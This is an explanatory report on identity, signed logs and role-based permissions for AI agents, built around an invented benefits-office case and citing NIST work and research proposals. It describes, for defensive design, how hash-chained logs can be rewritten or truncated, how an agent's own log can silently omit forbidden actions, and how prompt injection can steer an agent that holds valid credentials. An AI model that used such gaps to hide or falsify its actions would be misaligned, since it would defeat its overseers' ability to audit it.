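# Gating AI systems by role at deployment: verifiable identity, signed action logs and conditions for high-risk institutional use

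## Identity, signed logs and gating by role: the basic ideas

Gating by role means allowing an AI system to do a particular job only when the system, the person using it or the organisation running it meets the conditions for that job. Most current work on gating concerns AI agents, which can act through other software (changing a database entry, sending an email, paying a bill) as well as produce text. Institutions have long set similar conditions for people. A hospital checks a surgeon's licence, for example, and a bank limits which clerks can release a payment. This practice is harder to apply to agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that anyone with the files can run many copies of an agent at once, that the same input can lead it to different actions, and that it has no legal standing of its own, so responsibility has to attach to some person or organisation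 behind it.

In an invented case, a city benefits office uses an AI agent to handle housing payments. The agent reads case files, compares declared income with tax data, writes letters and can suspend payments. One morning it suspends the rent support of a tenant who has done nothing wrong. Nobody notices for two months, and the tenant loses the flat. An investigator must then find out which system acted, under whose authority, whether anyone had allowed it to suspend payments, and whether the office's record of that morning is reliable.

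A product's name is not enough to identify which AI system acted, because many copies of the product may be running. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the word *instance* for one running copy with its own user and history, roughly a single chat session. Two instances of the same product can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, one malfunctioned, or an attacker hijacked one. Ordinary traces do not separate instances, since an account identifies a user, and the key that a program presents to an online service usually identifies a user or a device. A request may include the AI system's name, but any attacker can copy that name.

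It is also unclear who gave the agent its authority. The *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, might be the office that put the agent to use (the *deployer*) or the caseworker who typed the instruction. And the agent may have passed part of the work to another agent.

### Proving who is acting

Most technical answers start from the hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as its fingerprint. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets two requirements for an approved hash function. It must be infeasible to find a text that produces a chosen fingerprint, or to find two different texts that share one. Changing a comma in a case file changes its fingerprint, so two people can check whether they hold the same hundred-page file by comparing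 one line.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed that exact text. The signature does not hide the text or stop an eavesdropper from resending a signed order. It identifies the signer only as someone who holds the private key. If forty agents in a benefits office share that key, an investigator can't tell from the signature which of them signed.

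A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner, so somebody has to vouch for the owner. An organisation called a certificate authority does this by signing a certificate, a statement that ties a name to a public key. A certificate is one type of credential, which is a signed statement that the holder has a certain identity, attribute or permission. Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires, so that later checks fail.

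An access token is a credential that a program sends to a service with each request, in place of a password. Under OAuth, the standard that much current work on agents builds on, a separate authorization server issues the token and sets what it permits. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who obtains them; safer kinds require a new signature with each use. Even a well-protected token may contain little detail about what it permits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives the example of an "email.send" permission, which lets an agent send email but doesn't specify the recipient or the task.

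Identifying, authenticating and authorising an agent are separate steps. Identifying an agent means saying which one it is, using an identifier that no other agent shares. Authenticating it means checking proof of that claim, such as a signature that matches the key in its certificate. Authorising it means deciding whether it may take this action, for this principal, now. The benefits office's agent may have authenticated correctly on the morning in question. Otsuka and colleagues stress that a valid credential establishes who is acting but gives no assurance about what the agent will do next. An attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads (a prompt injection), and the agent's credentials stay valid while it follows them. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's choice to use a tool should count only as a proposal, which other software then permits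 or refuses.

Practice lags behind this. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025), the main US government guidance on the topic, defines the subject of an identity check as a natural person.

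Institutions also need to define authorisation carefully. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The firm's agent emails an attachment to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in the agent's chat window. But firm policy requires prior approval, recorded on the authorisation server, that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The server's log contains no such approval, so if the log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim. Only the agent's own interface recorded the click, which makes it weak evidence of permission, and none of the records can show what the user understood or meant.

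### Permissions by role

Organisations usually decide who may do what through role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised in 1992. An administrator works out which operations a job requires, attaches those permissions to a role such as "caseworker", and assigns people to the role instead of setting permissions person by person. The method became an American standard in 2004. By 2010, it covered most users in organisations of 500 or more people, according to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* page.

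Gating by role suits caseworkers because their tasks are fairly stable and can be listed. It is harder to decide what access to give an agent that plans its own steps. The usual rule is "least privilege", which means each party gets only the access its job needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST consultation paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply that rule when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An agent with too little access stalls, so administrators are tempted to grant a lot.

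Broad permissions are risky even when each one is reasonable. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can leak a database because it may both read the database and send email. Ordinary access control can block a type of action entirely, but it generally does not take into account what the agent did earlier. The benefits agent legitimately needs to read tax data and write letters, but with those two permissions it could send one tenant's income details to another. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) adds that an agent can stay within its permissions and still fetch data it does not need or act against what its user intended.

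Roles still limit what a misled agent can do. An agent without permission to suspend payments cannot suspend one, even if an attacker deceives it. Some researchers want to keep this protection but give agents narrower permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations settled for roles because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software can set new permissions for each task, using the role as one input. The evaluation found this feasible. How widely this works probably depends on the instruction, since, as Surapani and colleagues observe, a request like "triage these tickets" states a goal and leaves the model to infer the operations.

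### A log of three entries

Whatever the permissions were, the investigator will want to know what the agent did, and the office will produce a log. A tamper-evident log lets others detect later changes, though it cannot prevent them. The basic construction is the hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint is computed from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, by Ma and Tsudik, writes this rule as Yᵢ = H(Mᵢ ‖ Yᵢ₋₁), where M is an entry's text, Y is its fingerprint, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The first entry has no predecessor, so its fingerprint is the hash of its text alone.

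Here is the benefits office's log, with made-up fingerprints of four characters (real ones often have 64):

| Entry | What goes into the hash | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "09:14 opened case 318" | 8c1f |
| 2 | "09:15 income check: no discrepancy" and 8c1f | 41ad |
| 3 | "09:16 suspended payment" and 41ad | e07b |

Suppose an employee wants the suspension to look justified and changes entry two to "discrepancy found". Hashing the new text with 8c1f gives, say, 9b36, which does not match the recorded 41ad. The employee can replace 41ad with 9b36, but then entry three's fingerprint no longer matches, because e07b was computed from 41ad.

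Someone who controls the whole log can easily get around this, because hash functions are public and quick to run. The employee recalculates entry three as well, gets 5d20, and now has a chain (8c1f, 9b36, 5d20) that passes every check. Signing the entries stops an intruder who lacks the key, but the office has its own key and can sign the new version. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genome designs, acknowledges that its hash chain exposes accidental corruption and tampering by outsiders, but not a rewrite by the log's own administrator.

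In an early scheme by Schneier and Kelsey, described in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the logging machine replaces its secret key after every entry, using a function that nobody can reverse. An intruder who breaks in at noon therefore cannot forge the morning's entries. The scheme gives much less protection against an office that was dishonest from the start, because that office could have kept the first key and used it to forge entries.

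Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If someone removes entry three, the remaining entries, 8c1f and 41ad, still form a valid chain. A reader would conclude that the agent opened a case, found nothing wrong and stopped. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and consider it realistic because the latest entries are the ones that record a break-in.

Both tricks fail if someone outside the office already has the latest fingerprint and the number of entries, and compares them with the log. If the city auditor had received "three entries, e07b" at 09:17, neither the rewritten log nor the shortened one would have matched. The copy has to leave the office before anyone has a reason to falsify it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, assumes that nobody trusts the log-keeper, who must give outsiders a signed summary after each event. If the log-keeper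 knows that nobody will check a particular summary, the log-keeper can change the events it covers without being detected. The outsiders also have to compare their summaries with each other, because a dishonest log-keeper could show them different versions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise argues that if an operator controls the append-only log of an agent's actions, everyone else still has to trust the operator.

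An outside copy of the log cannot reveal an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging design for agents that anchors its records on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In Zhao's email case, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. Zhao also gives a short proof of the general point, using two histories of the same month that are identical except that in one the agent took an extra, forbidden action and did not log it. The agent's records are the same in both, so no sound rule based only on those records can establish that every action was permitted. Refuting such a claim is easier because it takes only one proven violation.

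Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own supporting software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the proof gives good reason to expect this pattern for omissions. The practical remedy is to have a second system keep its own record. In the benefits office, the payment system has to process every suspension anyway, so it can keep its own list, and the investigator can check each list for entries missing from the other. Separate identities for agents and people also matter. In Zhao's case, the fourth email came from an account that a person might also have used, so the gateway's record could not establish that the agent had sent it.

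### What a gate can check

Logs help an investigator after the harm, while a gate works earlier, checking the conditions for a role and then allowing or refusing a request. A gate can be software or a procedure, and security documents call the software a policy enforcement point. A gate can check the user's role, the agent's role or the institution's intended use.

In the benefits office, a check on the user's role would establish whether the person giving instructions is a caseworker with the power to suspend payments. A check on the agent's role would establish whether the office has approved this agent to suspend payments or only to draft letters. A check on the institution's intended use, made before anyone switches the agent on, would establish whether a public office may let AI decide benefit cases at all, and on what conditions. Passing one check doesn't mean passing the others. A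 qualified caseworker with a well-tested agent may work in an office that has no right to use AI this way, and an office with every permit may be suspending payments with an agent it approved only to draft letters.

Nine current cases, among them research proposals, draft standards, an access programme and a law, divide roughly by whether they gate the user, the agent or the intended use. OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work gates the user, by verified profession. Four gate the agent: NIST's project on agent identity inside organisations, the Accountability-Gated Deployment proposal with its check before each consequential action, the signed permissions that let agents spend a customer's money, and Utah's pilot, which admits an AI system to one medical task in stages. Two gate the intended use. The European Union's AI Act sets conditions on "high-risk" settings, where errors or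 abuse can seriously harm people. The other case is government use of AI in the United States, which includes both the existing rules and a proposal to require congressional approval for sensitive functions.

The remaining two are the identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose and an auditing architecture in draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. They mainly supply a name for the instance and a record of its actions, which a gate or an investigator needs. Chan and colleagues would even have services keep admitting instances without an identifier, perhaps at a slower rate.

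## An identifier for each running AI system: the "IDs for AI Systems" proposal

Every aircraft has a tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that aircraft's repairs and incidents. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed a similar identifier for each running AI system in *IDs for AI Systems*. Earlier papers had touched on the idea, but this one worked it out at length, and much of the later work on naming agents builds on it.

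An ID in this proposal consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a string of characters that refers to exactly one instance. The attributes are any information that might help someone decide how to deal with that instance or investigate it afterwards, such as the company running it, a safety certificate or a list of past incidents. The ID can contain the attributes or link to them. For a first version, "IDs for AI Systems" suggests an identifier that combines a system code, shared by all copies, with a unique instance code. The first attributes would be a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of the system's known incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one created or came from.

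Chan and colleagues use "deployer" narrowly, to mean a company that runs an AI system for its users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. "Host" is a clearer word, because an organisation like the benefits office can deploy an agent without running it on its own computers. In the proposal, the host issues the IDs.

### Why the ID belongs to an instance

Information about a whole system has to hold for every user and every input, so it leaves out what happened in one conversation, such as an attacker planting an instruction. One instance's actions also don't affect another instance unless the two exchange messages or use the same resource, such as a bank account. If an attacker hijacks the benefits office's agent, the office therefore has reason to stop that agent but not every copy of the product.

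Existing user accounts and access tokens can't single out one instance of an AI system. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that collects recommendations for its user across many websites and begins to malfunction, spamming forums and overloading services with malformed requests. Each service can revoke the agent's token and perhaps block its internet address, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. Because each token works for only one service, complaints from different services are hard to connect to the same agent. With an ID, the services could all report the same identifier to the host, which could stop that instance and warn the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the host might ignore the reports.

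The boundary between instances is not always clear. If a user asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer and then continues from both versions, "IDs for AI Systems" counts two instances, each with a link to their common ancestor. A saved conversation that the user reopens keeps its old ID, since its history still matters. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new data, also changes the system code. Hosts can track these events inside their own software, but they can't easily detect when a user copies an old conversation into a new chat or writes a program that combines the answers of two instances into a third system.

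Later guidance still assigns identifiers to individual instances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists persistent agent IDs among its foundational controls and recommends making them specific enough to distinguish the actions of otherwise identical agents.

### Four conditions for trusting an ID

Suppose a bank receives a request from the benefits office's agent, with an ID attached. The bank needs four things to be true before it can rely on that ID, and Chan and colleagues match the first three to attacks and defences:

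| Condition | Attack | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|
| The ID arrived as its author wrote it | Tampering: someone alters the ID on the way | An encrypted connection, such as the one browsers use for secure websites |
| The named author really wrote it | ID spoofing: someone writes a false ID in the author's name | The author's digital signature, with a third party vouching for the key |
| The ID belongs to this instance | Instance spoofing: someone attaches another instance's genuine ID to their own | A verifiable tie between the ID and each output |
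| The bank trusts the author | None listed | None offered |

In instance spoofing, the least obvious of the three attacks, a thief copies a genuine ID along with its signature, so the copy still passes the check. The ID therefore has to be tied to the particular message the instance sent, so that it can't be used with a message from another source. The paper suggests C2PA, a technical standard that ties signed statements of origin to images and other content, as a model.

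The paper leaves the fourth condition and the accuracy of the attributes for others to work out. An ID can pass every check and still contain a mistake. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card.

A dishonest host is a more serious problem. *VET Your Agent* (2025) criticises earlier AI IDs for being voluntary and for lacking a formal threat model (a precise statement of who might attack and with what powers). It adds that several newer commercial schemes for agent credentials assume an honest host. All three defences in the table work against outsiders, but a host that wanted to hide its own error could sign a false ID, send it over an encrypted connection and tie it to the right message, and the bank would find nothing wrong.

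Even if the host is honest, an attacker could steal an ID and have an agent use it to send spam or break into a computer. The blame could then fall on someone without the money or expertise to show how the ID system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators never to treat an ID as conclusive evidence, and want everyone who can see an ID to learn when it has been compromised, but these measures would only limit the damage from theft, not prevent it.

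### Links between instances, and who may see them

An agent can create other agents to do parts of its work, and links between their IDs let an investigator trace the work back to its source. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different hosts, and each calls different victims. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police can trace a call to a sub-agent, then to the agent that created it, and finally to the user.

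According to "IDs for AI Systems", IDs might only save time in this case, because police could already ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' addresses. The scammer could also choose a host that issues no IDs. The telephone company could respond by refusing a line to any agent without one.

Chan and colleagues suggest selective disclosure, in which the host shows different attributes of an ID to different parties. For example, the host might show a user's verified name only to government authorities. If the standing instructions that a user or company gives an AI system contain private details, the host could disclose only whether those instructions include an attempt to switch off the system's safeguards. But the host cannot control what recipients do with the information.

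### Limited trials

The paper recommends limited experimentation with IDs, mainly where an AI system can greatly affect the world, such as by moving large sums of money or contacting people. Services would still admit instances without an ID. The paper is cautious because of the cost of building the ID system, the privacy risks and uncertainty about the wider effects.

One of those effects is that a voluntary ID may become mandatory in practice. Secure web connections became the norm without any central authority enforcing them, partly because browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked them. Chan and colleagues expect that agents with IDs might come to prefer dealing with one another, which would put everyone else at a severe disadvantage and leave users little choice but to accept the drawbacks of IDs. We don't yet have enough experience to judge how likely this is. In November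 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described frameworks for agent identity as too early in development to know whether they would work at scale.

### Adding a responsible person and an expiry date

The 2024 proposal left open whether an ID should be linked to a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats that link as a separate component, called identity binding. This means checking the identity of a legal person (a human being or an organisation) and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for good reason, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. The person identified need not bear all the blame, since an employee's manager or employer may share responsibility.

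The 2025 paper also treats certification separately. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use or how closely people supervise it, and someone must be able to revoke the certificate when it is no longer true. The ID then holds and presents the certificates and the bound identity.

A certificate's value depends on who issues it. The paper cites TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, apparently because less trustworthy sites had more reason to seek it. IDs for AI systems could also attract less trustworthy customers if the issuers are careless.

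The idea reached a wider group in May 2026, when researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to discuss AI safety. The meeting produced ten principles for managing agents. One of them, "traceable identity", is that each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that grant specific powers, expire after a set time and cannot be passed on by the agent.

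The principle mainly adds a division of labour. The model's developer should announce material changes, such as fine-tuning, so that others can check the agent again. The agent's developer builds the system that issues credentials, and the deployer manages them from issue to expiry. The cloud provider ties them to an approved computing environment, so a stolen credential is useless elsewhere. Long-lasting credentials are impractical for agents that exist only briefly. If an agent will outlive the session in which a user authorised it, organisations have to decide in advance whether its credentials lapse or someone must renew them.

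### Privacy across services

IDs are more useful than tokens because a single identifier follows an agent from service to service, but this also lets the services compare what they know. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) discusses this problem and gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their current employer finding out. That request reveals much more than a record of visits to airline websites would. If services can connect an agent's requests with one another and with its user, they can learn what the user wanted and what limits they had, as well as what they did.

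Chan and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2024. They compared tracking agents by their IDs to using cookies to follow people across websites, and warned that the times and details of an agent's activity could reveal its user even if the ID contained no name. They also worried that someone could steal the host's records linking IDs to accounts, or that a government could demand them.

One remedy is to give each service a different identifier for the same user. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) recommends this for people's identity numbers, so that nobody can join up records from two services. With agents, however, two forums that receive different identifiers can't tell that the same malfunctioning agent is spamming both. The host could tell if it kept a table matching the identifiers and both forums reported to it. That would probably be enough to stop the agent, but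 a thief or a government would want the table, so users would depend on the host to protect it.

### People who run their own models

The proposal relies on hosts to issue IDs, but people who run open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, on their own computers have no host. If services began to require IDs, these users would have to move to a host or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service that would issue IDs to them, much as the non-profit Let's Encrypt automatically issues security certificates to websites. They leave the details to future work. Such a service could confirm that several requests came from the holder of the same key, but it would have little way of knowing which model the holder was using, because the holder could replace the model at any time.

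China has gone further towards a national system. In June 2026 its market regulator released standards for connecting agents that include a unified identity code (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). A separate state-run system covers agents that people run on their own devices. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who helped build it, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity, including by a face scan, and passes the State Information Center a reference number without the name. The Center links that number to the agent's key and issues a credential. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents fresh proof that a verified person stands behind it, without revealing who that person is. To identify the person, a legal authority has to compel the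 Center to hand over the number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name.

This lets self-run agents get a credential without a host, and businesses never receive a name that they could leak. It is less effective at separating instances, because sub-agents that use their parent's connection to the system also share the parent's key. An investigator can therefore trace an action to the group but not to one member. Someone could also pay or pressure a stranger to pass the identity check, and the stranger could then register any number of agents. Both agencies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues acknowledge that nothing technical stops it from combining their records. They consider the design defensible only where the authority doing the tracing is under credible constraint. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, so their paper has no results from use.

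*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace agents without giving them IDs. An investigator puts distinctive text, such as an invented reference number, where the suspect agent will read it. The agent passes the text to its model, and the company hosting the model searches its logs from a short period around that time to find the account that sent it. Detection was nearly perfect in tests where the agent's operator did not try to avoid it. If the operator rewrites incoming text, the investigator instead uses an unusual combination of details that the agent needs for its task.

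The paper's example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its own evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was the company to contact. The tracing method works only if a company has logs, and Chocron and colleagues exclude models that run entirely on the operator's own computers. A criminal with a capable open-weight model can therefore avoid both IDs and this kind of tracing. The remaining option is for services to require an ID before the most dangerous actions. That would also shut out honest people who run their own models, unless someone builds a simple way for them to get an ID.

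### Identity or proof of authority

Flanagan writes that a service "may not even need to identify" an agent, because the information a service needs depends on its purpose. A service can check that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes cryptographic methods that would let an agent prove, for example, that it may read certain medical data without revealing its identity. Fitting these methods into existing identity standards and legal requirements is still difficult.

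Proof of authority is enough for deciding on a single request, but it doesn't help a service recognise an agent that has caused trouble before. For that, the service needs an identifier that stays the same across visits, though it need not reveal a name. Even then, as He and colleagues acknowledge, a service in their system that blocks one agent can't stop its unknown owner from registering another.

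Someone seeking compensation must be able to trace an AI system's action to a person or organisation. In the benefits office, the payment system could accept a suspension on proof that the agent had permission to order it, but an investigator two months later has to know which instance gave the order and who was responsible for it. The payment system doesn't need to store the caseworker's name if it stores the instance's identifier and someone the investigator can reach has kept a record linking the two.

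## Agent identity and delegated authority inside organisations: the NIST project

Linking an agent's actions to a responsible person is easier inside a single organisation, which controls the agent, the staff accounts and most of the services the agent uses. NIST chose to start with this case. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In February 2026 the NCCoE released a concept paper by Booth and colleagues on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. Much of the paper is questions for companies and researchers.

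The paper lists five areas of interest. Identification lets an access system distinguish agents from people, and agents that need approval from those that act alone. Authorization concerns which rights an agent gets and how services enforce them. Access delegation links particular users to the agents acting for them, and logging links each action to the agent that took it. The fifth area, tracking data flows, would record where an agent's prompts and inputs came from, so that a policy can take the source into account before the agent acts.

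The project covers agents that take instructions, fetch further information and may then act. It excludes models that answer only from their training, systems that only look up documents before answering, and agents from untrusted outside sources. It therefore covers the benefits office's own agent but not a tenant's agent that contacts the office. Booth and colleagues excluded outside agents because an enterprise has more control over its own agents and can see more of what they do. A later round could cover public-facing and personal agents. They suggest that the demonstration use agents for office work, security monitoring, or writing and deploying software.

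### From concept paper to demonstration

NIST took comments until 2 April 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). One respondent, the digital-identity company Spruce Systems (2026), wants each agent's identity tied to specific hardware, software and organisational boundaries, so that others can hold the organisation accountable for what the agent does.

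Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo also drew on the responses in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of 27 August 2026. They warn that early users of agents are repeating old mistakes, such as handing over their own passwords or issuing keys that stay valid for years. They want every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system operating it. They think the existing standards are good enough to start with but will have to evolve.

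In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The concept paper had described plans to apply NIST's guidance on that subject. The second post in the blog series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out on 27 October. Fisher and Galluzzo had said it would cover the principles that a durable design needs.

The project is still at the planning stage. In mid-November 2026 its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gave the status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". The NCCoE has published a summary of the responses and accepts further comments at any time. Galluzzo describes the laboratory demonstration as planned. The practice guide, which the concept paper calls the ultimate deliverable, has not been published,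 so for now organisations have to put the standards together themselves.

### One caseworker and one agent

Suppose Mara, a caseworker at the benefits office, asks the office's housing agent to compare the income declared in case 318 with tax data and draft a letter to the tenant. The concept paper lists standards that could support a job like this but doesn't explain how they would fit together. One likely combination works as follows.

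The office first registers the agent. In an example from Forkast News, a company registers a purchasing agent with a cryptographic identity, a human owner (the procurement director) and a list of what it may do. The housing agent needs all three, perhaps with Mara's manager as its owner. The office must then notify the case system, the tax-data service and the letter system that the agent exists. It can do this through the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard for messages that create, update and remove accounts. SCIM doesn't verify who is calling or control what they may do.

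When the agent starts, it has to prove that it is the program the office registered. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, lets it do this without a password stored in its settings, which anyone who copied the file could use to pose as the agent. In SPIRE, the software that usually implements SPIFFE, a small helper program runs on each machine. The housing agent requests an identity from the helper without presenting any secret. The helper checks with the operating system which process is calling, which account it runs under and which software package it came from. If these details match the office's register, a central server signs a certificate that ties the name "benefits-office/housing-agent" to a new public key. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper renews it automatically.

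This check is a form of attestation, which is signed evidence about the software behind a statement or action. It shows that an approved program is running on an approved machine. If the model runs at an AI company, though, the certificate covers only the office's software that calls the model. The certificate also doesn't record the instructions the model has read. Copies of the same program would normally share one SPIFFE name, so an office that wants to tell them apart has to add an identifier for each instance.

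Next, Mara grants the agent limited access through OAuth. She signs in, sees a list of what the agent is requesting, and approves it. The authorization server gives the agent a token, so the agent never receives her password. (In many workplaces an administrator consents once for all staff, and Mara would see no list.) An extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the agent request permission to read only case 318, whereas an ordinary OAuth permission might cover every case. The same method works for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data, because it relies on OAuth for permissions.

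If the token identified only Mara, the tax-data service would record that Mara had read the file. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, allows a token to identify the agent as well. The housing agent sends the authorization server Mara's token and proof of its own identity, and receives a new token with Mara as the "subject" and itself as the "actor". The server can also limit which service may accept the new token and set when it expires. With a further extension, DPoP, the agent signs each request with its own key, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it.

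Because the token names both, the office can apply both sets of permissions. Let U be what Mara may do, A what the office allows the agent to do, and T what this task needs. The agent should then get only what all three have in common:

allowed = U ∩ A ∩ T

Mara may suspend payments, but the agent may not, so the agent can't suspend one on her behalf. The agent may draft letters for any case, but today's task limits it to case 318. The token exchange standard allows this rule but doesn't require it, so the office has to configure its authorization server and services to follow it.

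South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar arrangement a year before the NIST paper, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their design uses three tokens. One identifies the user, the second describes the agent, and the third records that the user has delegated authority to the agent, within what limits and until when. Since few people can write access rules, users would describe the limits in ordinary language and software would translate them into precise rules. The translation can still be wrong, but a person can inspect the written rules and spot a mistake before the agent acts on them.

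People have begun to build such combinations. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *Agentic Security & Identity* (2026) runs one on a computing cluster, with two users, two agents, a tool, a model and an outside service.

Many agents skip all these steps because they run on an employee's computer, under the employee's account. If the housing agent ran this way on Mara's laptop, it could open whatever she can open, and other systems would treat its actions as hers. NIST expects people to keep using local agents because they are convenient. The August post suggests confining them in a sandbox, an environment where an agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the machine.

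### When the agent delegates to other agents

The housing agent may also pass on part of the work. Say that it (agent A) asks an income-checking agent in the same office (B) to verify the tenant's earnings, and B asks an agent at the employer's payroll company (C) to confirm one salary payment. Their permissions might look like this:

| Agent | Run by | What it may do in Mara's task | Permission ends |
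|---|---|---|---|
| A, housing agent | Benefits office | Read case 318 and the tenant's income data; draft a letter | 10:00 |
| B, income checker | Benefits office | Read the tenant's income data for March to May | 09:50 |
| C, payroll agent | Payroll company | Confirm whether the May salary matches the declared figure | 09:45 |

Each agent's permissions are a subset of those of the agent above it (C ⊆ B ⊆ A). Without this rule, an agent could gain access by delegating. Suppose B's own account can read the income of every tenant in the city. If B uses that account to answer A's requests, A can obtain records that neither Mara's token nor A's own role covers. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem, because B misuses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Narrowing permissions also limits the damage from an attack. If B reads a payslip in which someone has planted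 instructions, it can leak only three months of one tenant's income data.

An agent may also act for several principals within a single task, according to Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*. If Mara and a colleague share the housing agent, it has to keep their tokens apart and pass on the right one each time, or B will answer Mara's question using her colleague's permissions.

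Within an organisation, the simplest way to ensure that authority narrows with each delegation is to send every delegation request to the authorization server. Agent A requests a token that agent B can use, and the server refuses if the request exceeds A's own authority. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, carries the user's identity and the details of the original request along the chain of calls. NIST mentions it as a possible way to enforce this narrowing. Both methods need a server that every agent in the chain can reach and that every service trusts.

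*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that the holder can narrow without contacting a server. It uses a keyed hash, H, which only someone with the right key can compute. The server has a secret key K and issues a token with the text m, "Mara's request, case 318", and the tag t₀ = H(K, m). Before passing the token to B, agent A adds the restriction r₁, "income data only", and computes a new tag using the old one as the key:

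t₁ = H(t₀, r₁)

A sends B the two texts and t₁, but keeps t₀. B can add another restriction in the same way, but can't remove A's, because that would require t₀, which B can't work out from t₁. The server, which knows K, recomputes the tags in order and checks that the last one matches. But only someone with K can run this check. Later designs such as Biscuit use public-key signatures, which outsiders can check too.

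In its concept paper, NIST asks how to handle an agent acting "on behalf of" someone, but doesn't discuss chains of agents. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, tells developers who depend on deep chains to "expect to pioneer". Forkast News reported that no solution had been ratified by mid-2026.

### Why another organisation often can't check the chain

The payroll company has to decide whether to tell C about the tenant's salary. It receives a request from B, which acts for A, which acts for Mara. The company has never dealt with Mara and has no record of what she approved.

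The payroll company may not recognise the office's signatures. SPIFFE names and transaction tokens are valid within a "trust domain", a group of systems that accept the same signing authority, and the payroll company belongs to a different one. The two organisations could exchange public keys, but this would only let the company confirm that the office signed the request. The permission "case-318-income" also isn't defined in the payroll company's system, so its software can't tell whether "read May salary" is narrower or broader.

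Even a complete list of the agents involved would not be enough. The token exchange standard allows a token to list earlier actors, so the company could see that B acts for Mara and that A did so before it. But the list gives only their names, not the permissions each one held. The standard also requires services to base their decisions on the current actor and the token's main contents, and to treat the earlier actors as information only.

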